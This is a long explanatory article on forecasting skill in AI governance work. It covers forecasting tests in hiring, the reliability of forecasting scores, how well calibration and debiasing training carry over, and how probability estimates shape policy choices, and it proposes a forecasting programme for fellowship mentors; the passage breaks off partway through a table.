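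Real forecasts directly measure how accurately applicants predict the future, but the employer has to wait for the outcomes, and hiring rounds don't leave much time for that. In GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, applicants could expect a work test in January and a final decision in March, so any forecasting question would have had to resolve within about two months.

For a written forecast, the applicant gives a probability for a policy question and explains it, and graders mark the reasoning within days. This resembles the job more closely than a quiz does. It shows whether someone can find a sensible base rate, notice when a question's wording doesn't capture the real issue, and say what would change their mind. It doesn't show whether the probability is any good, and graders may simply reward length, as the human raters in Karvetski and colleagues' study did.

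Employers can avoid some of the wait for outcomes by comparing applicants with one another. The average forecast of a large group is usually fairly accurate, so an applicant's distance from that average can be used to estimate their distance from the outcome. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) reports correlations of 0.63 to 0.66 between scores of this general kind and real Brier scores, which leaves more than half of the variation in accuracy unexplained. The method also penalizes anyone who is right when the group is wrong. And if most applicants submit answers from the same AI model, the average will mostly reflect that model's forecasts.

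### What AI governance employers have said they use

No AI governance employer or fellowship seems to have said publicly that it gives applicants any of these tests. Work tests are common in the field, but the published descriptions don't mention forecasts. GovAI's research fellowship uses a 20-minute automated assessment followed by a paid work test. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* lists an abstract reasoning assessment, and its staff vacancy *Hiring Specialist* (2025) lists a paid work test without describing it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, had applicants for a strategist job write notes on part of its AI safety strategy in a paid, timed test. Open Philanthropy gave applicants work tests before interviews and graded the tests without knowing who had written them.

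Even organizations that specialize in forecasting describe their hiring in much the same way. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, supervises fellows through MATS, an AI safety research fellowship. According to MATS's *AI Futures Project*, the mentors want strong reasoning and writing, enthusiasm for the subject, independence and quick learning. It doesn't list a forecasting record as a requirement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Strategy Fellow* describes a one-hour work test and a paid, "writing-oriented" trial of five to ten hours. Any of these tests might include a forecast, since employers have good reason not to publish the tasks in advance.

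Yagudin, Grilo and Leech (2023) come closest to publicly recommending forecasts as a hiring test. In a review for the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers, they suggest calibration games and mock forecasting competitions as quick ways to select people. The review doesn't show whether the fellowship used them.

### Whether forecasting skill lasts

A forecasting test is useful for hiring only if accuracy reflects more than luck. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) examined this in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, using more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made on 199 events in the first two years of the IARPA tournament. They standardized scores within each question, so that people gained little by picking easy ones. Relative accuracy was still highly consistent across questions, with a reliability of 0.88 on a scale from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise).

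They also ranked people after the first 25 questions had closed, when the average person had attempted about 15, and followed the best 100 and the worst 100. Over the rest of the two years, the groups differed by an average of 0.54 standard deviations per question. So an early record predicted later accuracy overall, but not reliably on any single question. If the scores followed a bell curve, someone from the worse group would still beat someone from the better group on about 35% of questions.

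Some of this consistency probably came from the tournament rather than the people. The organizers randomly assigned volunteers to teams and training, and most volunteers stayed in the same group for the second year if it continued. A volunteer with helpful teammates would have looked skilled throughout. Habits such as waiting to forecast could also have persisted, an issue Hauenstein and colleagues raised about the training results.

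The researchers gave everyone about two hours of tests before the forecasting began. The table shows how strongly several factors went with accuracy (with signs reversed, so that a positive number means better forecasts):

| Factor | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Working in a team | 0.30 |
| Abstract pattern puzzles (Raven's matrices) | 0.23 |
| Political knowledge, two tests combined | 0.22 |
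| Training in probabilistic reasoning | 0.17 |
| Resisting an obvious but wrong answer (Cognitive Reflection Test) | 0.15 |
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the differences in accuracy. Two other measures of thinking style, including whether people saw themselves as "foxes" who know many small things or "hedgehogs" who know one big thing, were not significantly linked to accuracy. The correlation for the pattern puzzles fell from 0.22 on the first 50 questions to 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice narrowed the initial difference.

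*Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, by Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, found that intelligence and other traits helped to predict a forecaster's accuracy at first, but past accuracy became the stronger predictor once the forecaster had a long enough record. An applicant with 200 resolved forecasts on Metaculus has therefore given an employer better evidence than a quiz would. Few applicants have such a record, though, and most who do come from a small community of hobbyists.

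### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, led by Mark Himmelstein, have tried to measure forecasting skill in one sitting instead of over months of tournament forecasting. According to the latest abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the test takes an hour and explains 75% of the variation in how accurately people forecast a wide variety of events. It combines real forecasting questions with short reasoning tasks. One task tests whether people mistakenly treat 9 in 100 as a better chance than 1 in 10, and another tests how they change a probability after new evidence.

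The reasoning tasks can be scored immediately. According to a summary of the paper, these tasks alone explained about 40% of the variation in accuracy in an earlier version, and the whole test explained just over 60%. To use the whole test, the employer would have to wait a month or more for the forecasting questions to resolve.

*Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (Merkle, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) used data from the same project to examine how short the reasoning tasks could be. In a pilot with 170 people, the full set took about 103 minutes and had a correlation of 0.70 with forecasting accuracy, while a 17-minute selection reached 0.61. In the main study, with 1,194 people, the full set's correlation was about 0.67.

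One likely reason these correlations are so much higher than those in the tournament is that the tournament volunteers were an unusually able group. Their average on the Cognitive Reflection Test was 2.10 out of 3, almost the same as that of MIT students, and when nearly everyone does well on a test, its scores can't explain much of the difference in forecasting accuracy. The newer studies recruited people online, with a wider range of ability. Their forecasting questions were also all about numbers that change over time, which probably favours people who are good with figures.

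People shortlisted for an AI policy job will resemble the tournament's forecasters more than they resemble the general public. Merkle and colleagues found that most of the reasoning tasks gave more information about weak forecasters than about strong ones, so the tasks will probably help an employer choose among good candidates less than the headline figures suggest. Cut-offs are also risky. Two-thirds of known superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile on the Forecasting Proficiency Test, so an employer who considered only the top quarter would reject a third of them.

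GovAI's abstract reasoning assessment may already measure some of the same ability, since pattern puzzles were among the better predictors in the tournament. An employer that uses such an assessment would gain less from adding a forecasting test.

### How much luck there is in twenty questions

Imagine that an applicant's Brier penalty varies from one question to the next with a standard deviation of 0.25. The average over 20 questions then has a standard error of

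$$\frac{0.25}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 0.056$$

This is larger than many real differences between applicants, and nearly three times the gap of about 0.02 between trained and untrained tournament volunteers.

If two applicants answer different questions, both averages contain this error, and the gap between them has a standard error of about 0.079. An applicant with a true advantage of 0.05, which is large, would come out ahead only 74% of the time. Giving everyone the same questions reduces the error in the gap, because a surprising outcome then hurts every applicant's score. If the gap between two applicants on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.15, as assumed earlier for two people with prediction logs, its standard error over 20 shared questions is 0.034. The better applicant would then come out ahead 93% of the time with a true advantage of 0.05, but only 72% of the time with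 an advantage of 0.02.

Employers also have to choose from more than two people, and the top scorer among fifty applicants will usually have been lucky as well as skilled.

The tournament's reliability was 0.88, but people attempted an average of 121 of its 199 questions. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how a test's reliability changes with its length, implies a reliability of roughly 0.4 to 0.55 for 20 questions of the same kind, depending on whether 199 or 121 is used as the original length. About half of the variation in applicants' scores on such a test would be noise.

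Asking for values instead of probabilities can reduce that noise. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of asking 1,147 people about the same quantities, such as the future exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. In one format, people divided 100% among five ranges. In the other, they gave the five values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of not exceeding.

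| | Dividing 100% among ranges | Giving five values |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of six questions | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.76 |
| Correlation between first and last surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Variation in accuracy explained by the surveys in between | 17% | 66% |

One reason to ask applicants for five values instead of probabilities for ranges is that a bad forecaster who puts all the probability on one range can get a perfect score if a surprising result lands there. With five values, the score depends on how far off each one was. Some participants found this format confusing and gave values in the wrong order, so applicants would need a practice question. The format also doesn't work for events that either happen or don't. An employer can't ask for five values for whether a bill will pass, but can ask for them for how many cosponsors it will have by a certain date.

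### Accuracy and job performance

Even a perfect measure of forecasting accuracy would leave out most of what a policy researcher does, such as reading a bill closely, finding gaps in it and explaining them to a busy official. To justify a forecasting test, an employer would want evidence that people who score well on it later do well in the job, but no such evidence seems to exist for AI governance.

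The closest study examines other selection methods at MATS, which places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares fellows' applications with the ratings their mentors later gave them for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. It lists no author or publisher, but it probably comes from MATS staff or someone working for them, because it uses MATS's applicant data and was meant to inform the next selection round.

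| MATS round | Fellows | Variation in ratings explained by application |
|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 57 | 7.7% |
| 8.0 | 67 | 33.9% |
| 9.0 | 55 | 26.4% |

The accompanying text gives the figure as under 25%, which contradicts two of the three rows. The text might be reporting adjusted figures. With so few fellows and at least seven pieces of information about each in the later rounds, even useless information would appear to explain about 10% of the variation. A standard correction for this lowers 33.9% to roughly 25%.

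The information included education, a timed coding test and reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence, but nothing from a forecasting task. Nothing was a strong predictor in all three rounds, and the coding test had a small or even negative link with mentors' ratings. The results are weak partly because MATS could collect ratings only for people it had accepted. The analysis therefore can't show how well the applications identified people who would have struggled. Mentors' ratings are also imperfect, and are affected by a fellow's project and relationship with the mentor.

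According to the analysis, applications can at best identify the people least likely to succeed, and ranking the strongest fifth is "largely guesswork". A forecasting test might do better than the information MATS used, but it would need to be remarkably good to make a large difference. Suppose true forecasting skill correlated at 0.3 with performance in a policy job, which would be respectable, and a 20-question test had a reliability of 0.5. Test scores would then correlate with performance at only about 0.21 (0.3 times the square root of 0.5), enough to explain 4 to 5% of the variation.

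### AI models, insiders and applicants' time

An applicant working at home can now submit forecasts from an AI system that is about as accurate as a superforecaster. Applicants can also copy prices from public prediction markets, which are very hard to beat. In Dominus's analysis of ForecastBench, none of the 527 sets of forecasts was significantly more accurate than the market price after correcting for the number of comparisons. Applicants can also practise the reasoning tasks or give them to a model, because Merkle and colleagues have put the materials online.

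Policy Horizons Canada (2025), a Canadian government foresight group, suggests that employers may rely less on written work and more on supervised exams, group work and references, or may start testing how well applicants use AI. A forecasting test could include both a supervised section and one that tests AI use. The economists Caplin, Li and colleagues found that workers who judged their own abilities accurately made better use of AI assistance. This gives employers a reason to test calibration under supervision even if the person they hire will use a model every day.

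Familiarity with forecasting culture is a subtler advantage. An applicant who has spent time on Metaculus knows to mention a base rate, avoid 0% and 100%, and give a number where others would write "unlikely". A lawyer with ten years' experience of state enforcement may know none of these conventions and still judge better whether a state will sue. The conventions are quick to learn, so the employer can give everyone the same short introduction. A commenter on MIRI's announcement of an AI governance fellowship recommended telling all applicants what the selectors were looking for, so that those who already knew would have no advantage.

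The total time applicants spend on a test depends mostly on the stage of hiring at which they take it. GovAI's *Hiring Associate* describes the challenge of finding the top 30 candidates among 15,000 applications. If each application came from a different person, giving everyone a one-hour test would take 15,000 hours, more than seven years of full-time work, nearly all of it by people who would not get a place. Giving the same test to 60 finalists would take 60 hours. *On failing to get EA jobs*, an account by someone who had applied to many effective altruism organizations, argues for short tasks at the start and longer ones only in later rounds.

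### A design that an employer could defend

A forecasting exercise makes most sense for jobs that require estimating probabilities, such as grantmaking or advising on which bills deserve attention. The employer could give it only to shortlisted applicants, pay them for about 90 minutes, and send them a two-page guide with a worked example a few days earlier.

Applicants would spend the first half hour on a supervised video call, answering ten numerical questions in the five-value format without using AI. The questions would all have the same deadline and cover unrelated subjects for which there is no public forecast to copy.

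For the next 40 minutes, applicants would write a forecast of at most 300 words, using a short set of documents from the employer. The question might be whether, by March 1, 2027, a member of the new House will introduce a bill containing the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement. Two graders who don't know the applicants' names would judge whether the comparison cases were relevant, whether the probability followed from the reasons, and whether the applicant noticed anything important that the question left out. The word limit keeps graders from rewarding length. Graders shouldn't score the probability by how close it is to their own, because that would favor applicants who agree with them.

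In the last 20 minutes, applicants could review an AI system's forecast that contains a mistake, such as one that leaves out the Senate vote when estimating a bill's chance of becoming law, and explain how far they would rely on it. They could use any model for this part. Finding the mistake is closer to what they would do at work than making a forecast unaided.

The written forecast and the critique are samples of real work and could reasonably make up about a fifth of the work-test mark, with the rest coming from tasks such as analysing a bill or drafting a memo. The ten numerical answers should not affect the decision at first, because they are too noisy and most of the questions won't resolve in time. The employer can keep the answers, score them later and compare the scores with performance reviews a year after hiring. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.3 between the two takes about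 85 people, so most institutes would have to pool their results to learn whether to give the scores any weight.

A long public forecasting record should count heavily when a job consists mainly of forecasting, because accuracy is most of the performance the employer wants to predict. Applicants without a record could take the full Forecasting Proficiency Test under supervision, and the employer could give the most promising a few months of paid forecasting work before making a permanent offer.

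## Judging whether better forecasting means better policy judgment

A policy institute trains its staff in forecasting to get better advice about laws. For this to work, the skill that researchers gain on practice questions has to carry over to AI policy, and from one kind of probability task to another, which psychologists call transfer. The more accurate probabilities then have to change what people choose to do, and the new choices have to turn out better than the old ones would have. Psychologists have tested transfer in several experiments and measured choices in a few, but it is much harder to observe whether the choices lead to better results.

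### From trivia to petroleum engineering

*Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains* (Babadimas, Boras and colleagues, 2019) tested whether practice on general knowledge would help 54 petroleum engineering students and recent graduates at the University of Adelaide in their own field. Everyone first answered 30 general questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, by giving ranges they were 80% sure contained the answer. The researchers then formed two groups with similar results and emailed one group a training document. It showed each person their calibration curve, compared them with the other participants and advised wider ranges. Both groups then answered 20 more general questions and 20 about petroleum engineering, such as how much stiffer a certain sandstone is than coal.

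Before training, 42% of the trained group's ranges contained the right answer. After training, about 60% did on general questions but only 50% on petroleum questions. About half of the untrained group's ranges contained the right answer on every test, so the training gave no visible advantage in petroleum, the students' own field (p = 0.871).

The comparison with the untrained group may understate how much of the training carried over. The trained students had started slightly behind, and their 50% on petroleum was significantly better than their 42% at the start. By that measure, almost half the gain carried over. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was incomplete. With 25 people in one group and 29 in the other, they could easily have missed a benefit of several percentage points. They also didn't assign people at random, and they moved two students who failed a short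 quiz on the training document into the untrained group.

Their explanation is that the students didn't recognize that the skill applied. Someone who has just learned to give wider ranges for rivers may not think of doing the same for rocks, perhaps because people think differently about questions in their own field. The study didn't test this explanation, but Babadimas and colleagues suggest it could easily be tested by telling people to use what they have learned. A less hopeful finding is that the 31 participants who had already taken a course that taught calibration were no better calibrated than the others.

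The football study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues was more encouraging. Its 153 business students practiced on general questions in an app and then predicted games. Although both the subject and the task changed, the training modestly improved their calibration and Brier scores. But matching similar students can balance only the characteristics the researchers measured. If more motivated students got more from the training and also worked harder on their forecasts, some of the apparent benefit would be due to their motivation. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

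Two small studies with different weaknesses can't establish how much calibration practice on one kind of question helps with another. Martin and Mandel, who had far more participants, found that scored feedback did not improve calibration even on the kind of question people were practising. Trivia practice will probably help a policy researcher a little with forecasts about bills, and practice on bills will probably help more.

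People may also be less overconfident at work than in a quiz. Volunteers in the IARPA tournament could research their questions for weeks, and *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* puts their overconfidence at only about 3%. Training and teamwork together reduced it to 1%. An analyst with time to look things up could similarly have only a few points to gain from better calibration.

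### From one kind of judgment to another

Changing the task can affect calibration as much as changing the subject. Kelly and Mandel's analysts, for example, became better calibrated when giving ranges but worse calibrated on true/false questions about the same cities.

People who forecast well also seem to be good at other kinds of judgment. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave several tasks to superforecasters, to less accurate forecasters from the same tournament and to undergraduates. In one task, a patient has an 80% chance of one disease, and the only available test distinguishes between two less likely ones. Ordering the test would be a mistake because no result would change the treatment. A policy team makes the same mistake when it commissions another legal opinion even though every possible answer would lead to the same recommendation.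 Other tasks asked people to choose the evidence that best separates two explanations, or to work out how much a positive mammogram raises the chance of cancer.

In the study by Mellers and colleagues, superforecasters did as well as or better than the other groups on the measures of judgment. But they had already been selected for their accuracy in the tournament. They were also more intelligent and open-minded than the average forecaster, and they had worked in teams, while the less accurate forecasters in the study had worked alone and without training. The result therefore supports hiring good forecasters more strongly than it supports expecting a course to produce good all-round judgment.

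Research on debiasing, which teaches people to avoid particular thinking errors, comes closer to testing the effect of a course. In two experiments in *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned people to watch a half-hour video or play a computer game for about an hour. In the first experiment's game, players search for a missing neighbour and get personal feedback on their biased decisions. The first experiment covered three errors, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The second covered three others, including anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first number one sees. About 240 people completed the training in each experiment. They answered bias questionnaires before it, immediately after it and two or three months later.

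| Reduction in overall bias (standard deviations) | Immediately | Two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| First experiment, video | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Second experiment, game | 1.74 | 1.16 |
| Second experiment, video | 1.75 | 1.07 |

These are very large effects for an hour or less of training, and some of the improvement appeared on kinds of question the training hadn't covered. The first game taught players to avoid three forms of confirmation bias, and the questionnaire tested those three and three others. Two months later, players had improved by 0.65 standard deviations on the untaught forms, no less than on the taught ones.

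Neither experiment had an untrained group, though, so part of the improvement could have come from answering similar questionnaires three times. The comparison between the game and the video doesn't have that problem, and it suggests that knowing what a bias is and avoiding it are different skills. Immediately after training, people who had watched the video were better at identifying the biases by name, but in the first experiment people who had played the game showed less bias.

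The game gave people practice and feedback on several problems with different structures, which may be why its lessons carried over better than those in the Adelaide document. Babadimas and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on several tasks improved calibration on a new task, though less than on the practiced ones.

### When a better probability changes a choice

Suppose that preparing for a bill costs an institute 3 units of effort and returns 5 units of value if the bill passes, and nothing if it fails. If the chance of passage is $p$, the expected gain from preparing is

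$$5p - 3$$

The expected gain from preparing for a bill is positive when $p$, the bill's chance of passing, is above 60%, so the institute should prepare for bills above that threshold. A researcher who puts the chance at 90% will recommend preparing, with an expected gain of 1.5 units. Suppose the researcher then learns that only 58% of the bills they had called 90% likely passed. (Friedman's officials were about this overconfident.) At 58%, the expected gain is −0.1 units, so the researcher should now recommend against preparing.

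If preparing costs only 1 unit, the threshold falls to 20%. The researcher's original 90% and the corrected 58% are both far above it, so the institute prepares either way, even though the forecast has improved a great deal.

Even a correction that reverses a decision may be worth little. At a 58% chance, preparing at a cost of 3 units loses 0.1 units per bill on average, so the correction saves 2 units across 20 bills. The researcher could help the institute much more by learning to tell the bills apart. For example, ten of them might have an 86% chance and ten a 30% chance, which still averages 58%.

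| What the researcher says about the 20 bills | Bills the institute prepares for | Expected total gain |
|---|---|---|
| All have a 90% chance | 20 | −2 |
| All have a 58% chance | 0 | 0 |
| Ten have an 86% chance, ten have a 30% chance | 10 | 13 |

The institute wastes a little less effort when its forecasts are correctly calibrated, but it needs discrimination to see where its effort will be useful. If discrimination comes mainly from studying the subject, as it did in Stone and Opel's experiment, learning how Congress schedules its votes may improve an institute's choices more than a calibration course would.

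### Rounding, wording and hesitation

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, measured how much accuracy vague language loses. They took 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project and rounded them to imitate the expressions that intelligence agencies use. The seven steps correspond to phrases such as "very likely", the three steps to low, moderate and high confidence, and the two steps to verbs such as "we assess", which mean only that something is probably true. The table gives the average increase in the Brier score:

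| | Seven steps | Three steps | Two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained people in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236% | 562% |

On the median question, rounding superforecasters' forecasts to three levels made their scores 55% worse, and rounding to two levels made them 142% worse. These percentages are so high partly because the scores were close to zero to begin with. A 99% forecast that comes true has a penalty of 0.0001, but rounding it to 83%, the middle of the top third of the scale, raises the penalty to 0.028.

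Whether the lost accuracy matters depends on the threshold for acting. If the institute prepares for any bill with more than a 20% chance, rounding 99% to 83% doesn't change its decision. But rounding 30% to 17%, the middle of the bottom third, leads it to ignore the bill. If preparing takes 1 unit of resources, the institute misses an average net gain of 0.5 units.

A decision-maker may also completely misread a vague phrase. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately agreed that the Bay of Pigs plan to invade Cuba had about a 30% chance of success. In their written report to President Kennedy, they described this as "a fair chance". Friedman and colleagues recount that the report's author expected readers to take this as "not too good", while Kennedy thought it meant the odds were favourable. Calibration training would not have helped the Joint Chiefs, because their forecast was already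 suitably pessimistic and the problem was how they reported it.

Expressing chances as numbers instead of words can change which policies officials support. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave 407 national security officials fictional proposals and randomly varied whether the chances appeared as words or percentages. In one group, 199 officials considered a hostage rescue. Their average support for it on a seven-point scale was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with percentages, while support for waiting for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with percentages. In the other group, 208 officials considered a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces, and percentages made no significant overall difference to their support. The cases had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether officials who saw percentages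 chose better.

It also found that when people had to estimate probabilities themselves, those who answered in percentages were more overconfident than those who answered in words, and the effect was strongest among the least accurate. An institute that starts demanding percentages from staff who have never practised giving them may therefore get clearer but more overconfident advice.

### An unannounced test for business students

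To test whether training improves choices, researchers need a decision with a correct answer and participants who don't realize it is connected to the training. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes such a test at HEC Paris, a business school. Graduate students signed up to play the game about the missing neighbour for 80 to 100 minutes. Before or after their session, they had to solve a business case in one of their ordinary classes, with a different teacher and no mention of the game.

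The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Each student led a motor racing team that could withdraw from a race and accept a sure loss, or compete and risk an expensive engine failure. The day of the race was cold. A graph of the temperatures at which engines had failed showed no clear pattern. Only students who compared it with a second graph, of races without failures, could see that the engine was almost certain to fail in such cold.

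Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, which was the wrong answer, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had played it. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 19%, although the paper's abstract gives it as 29%. Trained students also wrote fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07 for untrained students), as would be expected if the training reduced confirmation bias. They did not write significantly more arguments against racing.

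The students chose their own sessions, so training before the case was not randomly assigned. Those who trained first also scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test, so they may have been more careful thinkers anyway. Sellier and colleagues adjusted for the scores, then looked only at the 94 students who played the game within three days before or after the case. These students should have been more alike, and the gap among them was larger (48.0% against 72.7%).

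A harder problem is that the correct answer was also the cautious one. The results might have looked much the same if the game had only made people more hesitant, as Friedman's briefing on overconfidence did. The trained students were less confident in their decisions. Sellier and colleagues found that this did not account for the effect, but a second case in which racing was the right choice would have been more convincing.

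They also report that the benefit was no weaker among 57 students who had trained more than six weeks earlier. Of these, 63.2% chose to race, not significantly different from the 56.8% among students who had trained recently. But with so few people, it isn't clearly different from the 72.2% among untrained students either, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weak. According to a PsyPost article about the study, it was a single field experiment, and researchers still need to replicate the effect in other domains.

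For policy institutes, the experiment is the most encouraging of those described here, because the students had to make a choice and nobody prompted them to use their training. But the game taught them to look for evidence against their own view, not to put probabilities on events, so the experiment doesn't show what a forecasting course would do. The students were also deciding about a race rather than a policy, and most of those who were trained still got it wrong.

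### What a perfect forecast leaves out

Suppose a forecaster knew for certain that a bill would pass. In the earlier example, the institute should then prepare, and its expected gain would be 2 units. But this knowledge would not help anyone decide whether the law was good.

That decision also depends on other numbers, some of which aren't forecasts, so two people can agree on every probability and still give opposite advice. Suppose the law would cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic incident from 2% to 1%, as in the illustration at the start, and complying with it would cost $200 million a year. Someone who considers such an incident equivalent to losing $10 billion values the reduction at 1% of that, or $100 million a year, and should oppose the law. Someone who considers it equivalent to losing $30 billion values the reduction at $300 million a year and should support the law.

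A recommendation can also identify the option with the best chance of success without showing that it is worth choosing. When General Stanley McChrystal asked for 40,000 more soldiers for Afghanistan in 2009, he said they offered "the best prospect for success". Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser point out that the important question was whether the soldiers would raise the chance of success enough to justify the cost. An AI policy institute deciding whether to lobby for a bill, like a funder deciding on a grant, needs to estimate the chance of success both with and without its help.

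The results of a decision are a poor guide to its quality, even when they are known. If the institute prepares for ten bills that each have an 86% chance, it will usually waste effort on at least one, but that doesn't make the decision wrong. At the panel covered by Harvard Kennedy School, Juliette Kayyem, a former US homeland security official, argued that disaster managers should judge themselves by the harm they avoid. A response that ends with 4,000 deaths may be a success if 100,000 people would otherwise have died. This standard is sensible, but it depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can score. Kayyem also wanted prediction to lead up to the decision and a human to take responsibility from there.

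### The argument over transfer

People who advise on policy make forecasts whether or not they write them down. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that beliefs about uncertain outcomes underlie decisions such as raising the minimum wage or negotiating a trade deal with China. Such beliefs also underlie a memo that recommends supporting a weak AI bill now instead of waiting for a stronger one. Suppose the weak bill is worth 2 units and the strong one 5, and passing the weak bill would rule out the strong one for years. If blocking the weak bill leaves a chance $p$ of getting the strong one and otherwise produces nothing, the institute should support the weak bill when $5p < 2$, or when $p$ is below 40%.

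Two colleagues who put the chance of an event at 25% and 60% can give opposite policy advice. If neither states a number, they may argue about principles when they actually disagree about a forecast. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic (2017), in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments*, argue that tournaments can improve policy decisions partly because they force people to replace vague predictions with numbers. Stating numbers exposes the disagreement whether or not anyone becomes more accurate, so this is a good argument for forecasting even if much of the disputed gain from tournament training turns out to reflect timing and the choice of questions.

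A sceptic can answer that the memo depends just as much on the 2 and the 5. If the strong bill is worth 10 units instead of 5, the threshold falls from 40% to 20%, and the colleague who said 25% should switch sides. How much good each law would do is mostly a question about cause and effect, and a person can win a forecasting tournament without answering any questions of that kind. A defender of forecasting can break some of that value into checkable events, such as how many developers will submit to an audit under each version. When a government tries a policy in a few places first, an analyst can also practise causal judgment by forecasting the measured difference between those places and the rest, but a national AI law usually applies to everyone at once.

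Tournaments also supply the questions. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers could choose which of IARPA's questions to answer, but they didn't write them. A policy researcher may contribute most by asking a question nobody else has thought of, such as whether a bill's definition of "developer" covers a company that modifies another company's model. Answering other people's questions gives no practice at this. Keeping a private forecast log gives some, because the researcher has to work out which events would show that a memo was wrong. But a good forecast on a trivial question still counts as much toward the score as a good forecast on an important one.

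More accurate forecasts can't resolve disagreements about values, but forecasting can make those disagreements easier to see. Once two colleagues find that they agree on how likely a strong bill is to pass and what it would do, they know that their remaining disagreement is about what matters, and they can stop looking for evidence. The sceptic worries that people adjust their forecasts to fit the conclusion they prefer. Scoring discourages this when people forecast whether a bill will pass, but not when they forecast its effect on catastrophic risk, because nobody will ever know who was right.

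The limits of forecasting are especially clear in negotiation, because a negotiator is trying to change the outcome. Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing because one senator insists on an exemption for small developers. A forecaster who correctly estimates 30% may still not know which compromise would raise the chance to 70%, and publishing the estimate might lower the chance by discouraging the bill's supporters. Forecasting is more useful for deciding when to settle. Suppose holding out for a strict clause has a 30% chance of working and is worth 10 units if it works and nothing if it fails, while a compromise is worth 4 units for certain. Holding out is worth 3 units on average, so the negotiator should accept the compromise. A negotiator who overconfidently put the chance at 60% would expect 6 units and refuse, a mistake that calibration training could prevent.

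Ordinary scoring helps least with rare disasters, which are the main concern of many people in AI governance. Suppose the true yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% and an analyst says 0.1%. This error worsens the analyst's expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Saying 59% about an event with a 50% chance worsens it by 0.0081, a hundred times as much. Yet the first error may be far more serious for a policy decision. If a catastrophe would cost 10,000 units and a safeguard that prevents it for a year costs 50, the analyst who says 0.1% expects the safeguard to save only 10 units and rejects it, although it would save 100 on average.

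The logarithmic scoring rule corrects part of this. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Saying 0.1% instead of 1% then adds an average of 0.014 to the penalty, and saying 59% instead of 50% adds 0.016, so the two errors count about equally. But nearly all of the penalty for underestimating the catastrophe comes in the year when it happens, and at 1% a year that takes about a century on average. An analyst could get faster feedback by practising on rare events that have many chances to happen, such as data breaches at hundreds of companies. That would teach the analyst to take the difference between 0.1% and 1% seriously, but not how to estimate the chance of something that has never happened.

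Researchers could test part of this argument with a trial that measures policy choices directly. They could randomly assign policy staff to a forecasting course or to an equally long course on reading legislation. A few weeks later, without mentioning the course, they could ask both groups for advice on real decisions from unfamiliar countries, where the costs and results are already known. Acting should be the right choice in half the cases and waiting in the other half, so that caution alone wouldn't improve anyone's results. If each person made one decision, the trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Paris. If each person made several decisions, fewer people could be enough.

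## Using these tools as a mentor

A mentor with one or two fellows can't run a trial of policy choices, but can regularly compare each fellow's predictions with what happened. AI governance fellowships leave little time for this, according to their published descriptions. MATS lasts ten weeks, and Pivotal, a research fellowship in London, lasts nine. In GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, fellows spend two weeks exploring before they settle on a project, and they meet their supervisors weekly. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* starts with a two-week event, followed by ten weeks of work with a mentor and a presentation in the final week.

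Mentor meetings are short, so forecasting practice has to fit into about ten minutes a week. At MATS, one strategy and forecasting mentor offers half an hour a week by default, and a governance mentor offers about an hour. MATS's *McKenna Fitzgerald* lists one to two hours.

None of these descriptions mentions scoring fellows' predictions, and nobody seems to have tested a programme like the one below. Experiments support two parts of it: writing down estimates before discussing them, and holding people accountable for both their results and their reasoning. The rest is based on practitioners' opinions or common sense.

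### Ten weeks and fifty predictions

The fellow starts with a calibration exercise of about 40 minutes, then discusses the results with the mentor for 20 minutes. This may also make later discussions more useful. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Ike Silver and Barbara Mellers described research that found group discussion works best when members know how reliable their own judgment is.

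After that, the fellow writes about five predictions a week, nearly all of them about the project. An invented but realistic schedule might look like this:

| Week | Main activity | New predictions | Settled by the end of week 10 |
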